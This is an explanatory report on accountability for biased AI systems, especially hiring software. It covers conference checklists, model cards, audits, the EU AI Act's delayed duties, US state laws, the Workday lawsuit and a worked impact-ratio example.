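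It is less clear that they thought hard about it. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it. Neither analysis of the statements could show whether writing one led anyone to change a project.

In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "NA" to each question and give a reason in one or two sentences. The conference will reject any paper without a checklist before review, according to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025). One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. The guidelines in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024)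 list unfair decisions about specific groups as an example of a negative effect.

Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. *ModHiFi* (2025), on ways to modify trained models, explains that the work is foundational and has no particular application. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), on statistical testing, the authors wrote that they had briefly discussed a benefit but no negative effects. Both answers are candid, and the second may be reasonable for such abstract work. But the academic Widder and Nafus interviewed gave much the same reason for ignoring harms from a procedure with almost endless uses.

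Reviewers may take a weak answer into account, but the only automatic penalty is for leaving out the checklist. Automated checking would not solve this. When NeurIPS tried an AI checklist assistant in 2024, the organisers found that authors could get a better assessment by inventing justifications.

### Model documentation and internal audits

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model cards that state a model's uses and limits and give results separately for different groups. In most places, no law requires a card, and developers face no penalty for leaving one half empty. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers usually described how they had trained the model but were much less likely to fill in the sections on limitations and evaluation.

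An internal audit goes further, because somebody other than the developers has to examine the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, borrowing from industries such as aerospace and medical devices. Auditors work alongside the developers and finish before release:

1. They define the product's purpose and ask whom it could harm.
2. They map who is building it and who will be affected.
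3. They collect documents, such as model cards and records of the data.
4. They test the product, concentrating on failures that are likely or severe.
5. They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree with the developers on a plan to reduce the risks.

If a company audited the hypothetical skin-cancer tool this way, the first step should raise the question of dark skin, and the fourth should reveal the missed cancers. Outside auditors such as Buolamwini and Gebru could test products only after release, when people might already have been harmed. Internal auditors can test earlier, but they share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledged. The company also still decides whether to release the product, so managers can ignore the auditors unless the company has given somebody the power to stop them. The paper is a proposal with invented examples,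 so it does not show how many faults such audits catch.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on what they publish about their general-purpose models. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed little about their training data, computing power and what happened after release. The index's makers also revised the questions for 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the fall reflects a harder test and a different group of companies. Companies face no penalty for a low score, and the 2024 gains evidently depended on their willingness to answer.

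Businesses' own reports are more encouraging. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, and the number of jobs in AI governance grew by 17%. These figures don't show what the new staff have the authority to decide, or whether a policy has ever delayed a product.

### A named owner who can stop a release

Stanford HAI illustrates accountability with a platform that names an owner for a high-risk system, sets limits on harm and records who can approve a release. A similar rule for bias might require one manager to see the system's error rates for each group at least two weeks before launch. If the gap between groups exceeded a limit set in advance, she would have to refuse to approve the launch, and only the chief executive could overrule her, in writing. Launching without her signature would count as misconduct by the product manager.

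Each part of that rule addresses a failure that practitioners described to Ali and colleagues. The early date keeps the review from coming too late to change anything, the fixed limit lets engineers know what score they need, and the written overruling makes it clear who took the risk. There is no good direct evidence that companies with such an owner release fairer products. The closest experiment involved AI agents, and naming a safety lead helped on one of two jobs. An owner whose bonus depended on the launch might also approve almost anything.

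### Protection for people who report harm

An employee may still need to report a problem to someone with more authority than the owner. The laws that protect employees who do this were mostly written to address other harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and requires them to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The act would not normally protect an engineer who reported that a model marked down Black applicants.

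Federal employment law bars an employer from retaliating against staff who oppose unlawful discrimination. The law should protect a recruiter who complains that her company's screening software rejects too many women. It is less clear that the law protects an engineer at the software vendor who makes the same complaint, because the applicants were seeking jobs at other companies.

In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. If they are dismissed, their employer must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. But the act's main rules on hiring software do not apply yet, so employees have little to report.

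### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The AI Act classes software for sorting job applicants as "high-risk". Its duties for such systems cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, as Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* explains. Providers and deployers have different duties:

| Stage | Provider, such as a software company | Deployer, such as an employer |
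|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the risks, examine the data for bias, and write documentation and instructions | Appoint trained overseers with real authority, and inform workers |
| During use | Monitor how the system performs | Follow the instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and tell applicants about the system |
| When a serious problem appears | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities |

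A company that breaks these rules could pay up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two.

This division of duties addresses the problem of companies leaving the checks to each other. The provider must test the system before selling it, and the deployer must watch for harm afterwards. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

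None of the duties in the table applies to makers or users of hiring software in December 2026. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include most hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidance to comply.

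Some rules already apply. Employers may not use AI to guess the emotions of workers or job applicants, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that uses a chatbot to interview applicants must make sure they know it is a machine. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* says the delay did not affect this duty. National laws against discrimination also still bind employers, whatever software they use.

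The Omnibus amendment may make bias easier to find. European privacy law restricts the use of data on race, health and other sensitive traits, which makes it hard to compare a system's errors across groups. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

### State laws on the largest AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 assign clear duties, but they target disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hiring model that unfairly rejected 100,000 women would not meet that definition.

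Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and fines reach $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law also takes effect in 2027, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

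### Laws on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado came closest to a general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its 2024 act would have made developers and deployers of high-risk systems take reasonable care to avoid it, and would have required annual impact assessments. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than two months before the 2024 act was due to take effect.

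The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* adds that employers must provide for human review. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that software influenced the decision and ask a person to reconsider, but the law does not require anyone to test the software for bias beforehand.

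New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that relies heavily on software to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before use, and to publish selection rates by sex and race. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can report a large gap between groups and keep using the software.

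In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, and the law lets each employer decide whether the law covers its software, so outsiders can't tell how many broke it. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

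Connecticut has taken a simpler approach that requires no new documents. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 employers there cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI.

### The lawsuit against Workday

American courts are still deciding whether a software vendor is liable to the people its software screens out. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

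In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate impact claim continue. Disparate impact means that a practice shuts out one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody meant it to. The federal ban on job discrimination covers employers and their agents. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026), but accepted that it could be an agent because employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of choosing candidates.

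The judge seemed worried about a gap in the law. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know about the screening would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

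Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a vendor's liability depends on how much weight its software carries in the hiring decision. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older workers is only a tool, and its maker is not liable. A vendor whose software rejects people before any human opens their files is the employer's agent. Software that only recommends candidates falls in between, and Chang would look at how often recruiters overrule it. If they almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no agreement with the employer, so it would not be liable on this theory.

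Chang also notes that California wrote a similar rule into its employment regulations in October 2025. The agreement between the judge, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers supports his view, but it is less independent than he claims, because the regulators finished their rule after the judge's order and the lawyers had an obvious incentive to adopt her reasoning.

The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its products look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

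On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse class actions on the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says it made none of the decisions and there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence that the software is harmless, because most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected. A fair test would compare rejection rates among everyone who applied.

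The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. An April 2025 order directed federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority, so private lawsuits like this one now matter more.

### A biased hiring model and three companies

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. Alder trains a model to score CVs, using ten years of records from a client that rarely hired anyone who had taken a career break. Birch buys the model and builds it into recruitment software that it sells under its own name. Cedar, a retailer with shops in the United States and Europe, uses the software to rank 1,000 men and 1,000 women applying to be shop managers. Its recruiters open only the top-ranked files, which belong to 300 of the men and 180 of the women.

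The usual measure, called the impact ratio, divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

(180/1,000) / (300/1,000) = 0.18/0.30 = 0.60

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. With this many applicants, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

| Company | What it could have checked | Who could hold it to account in the US | What changes in the EU in December 2027 |
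|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | How the old records treated career breaks | Probably only Birch, under their contract | It must give Birch the information Birch needs to comply |
| Birch | Selection rates for men and women in the finished software | Applicants, if courts treat it as Cedar's agent | Regulators can fine it as the provider |
| Cedar | Selection rates among its own applicants | Applicants, because it is the employer | Regulators can fine it as the deployer |

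Cedar has the weakest excuse. A rejected woman could sue under federal law without proving that Cedar meant to discriminate, and Cedar would have to show that avoiding people with career breaks was necessary for the job. Cedar could not avoid liability by saying that Birch wrote the software. The woman could bring a similar claim under European equality law.

Birch would reply that Cedar's recruiters were free to open any file. By Chang's reasoning, this defence would fail because the recruiters never looked below the top of the list. If they had read every application and often ignored the ranking, Birch would have a much better defence.

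Alder made the original mistake but is the hardest for an applicant to hold responsible, because it has no agreement with Cedar and did not reject anyone. Birch could demand compensation from Alder if Alder had lied about the data and their contract covered this. The three state laws on frontier AI would not help either, even if Alder were a very large company, because this harm is not a catastrophe as they define it.

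Contracts can also shift the cost of discrimination claims. Suppose Birch's terms make Cedar pay for all of them. Chang regards such bargaining as a normal way to share risk, but it could leave Birch with little reason to test its software. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from January 2027 developers and deployers in Colorado will not be able to shift responsibility for discrimination by contract.

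All this assumes that somebody calculates the ratio of 0.60. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection and may not know that software was involved. In New York City, Cedar would probably have to publish the ratio. Elsewhere, an applicant would have to sue first and then ask the court for the data, which may be incomplete. According to Workday, the data the applicants obtained for their lawsuit do not include ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

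### Power, blame and cost

Critics say that these measures produce paperwork without giving anybody power. The evidence supports this criticism where the only penalty is for a missing document, as with the NeurIPS checklist. But documents can matter when an outsider can act on them. The ratio Cedar published would not violate New York's audit law, but an applicant's lawyer could use it in a discrimination case. Pay reporting in Denmark also suggests that publication can change what employers do.

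A second objection is that the blame will fall on junior staff. Schiff and colleagues report the criticism that companies shift responsibility onto designers and experts to keep attention away from business decisions. They think this is true of some companies but too harsh as a general account, because any large organisation contains people with competing aims. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a related pattern in which a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

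Rules on human oversight could have this effect. If Cedar told a junior recruiter to "oversee" 2,000 rankings in an afternoon, she would be easy to blame. The AI Act guards against this by requiring overseers to have training, support and authority, though regulators will have to check that they do. Duties can also fall too far down the supply chain, as in the settlement with Robert Williams, which bound Detroit's police but not the makers of the software. A sensible test is whether the person who would take the blame could have stopped the release or use of the system without risking her job.

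Small developers have a fair complaint about cost. A $50,000 audit takes 5% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. Choosing a method also takes time. Schiff and colleagues cite a review that found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, few of them well tested. Chang replies that recruiters and staffing agencies have faced liability as agents for decades and their industries have survived, though this is less reassuring about the smallest companies in those industries.

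Lawmakers have answered this objection in different ways. The frontier laws mostly exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, and the AI Act lowers the maximum fines for small ones. Alston & Bird point out that Colorado's new law has no exemption for small businesses that use AI, although it also imposes lighter duties on everyone. A revenue threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks, because only rich companies can train the largest models. It works poorly for hiring software, because a company with ten employees could sell a product that screens a million applicants. A threshold based on the number of people screened would track the possible harm more closely.
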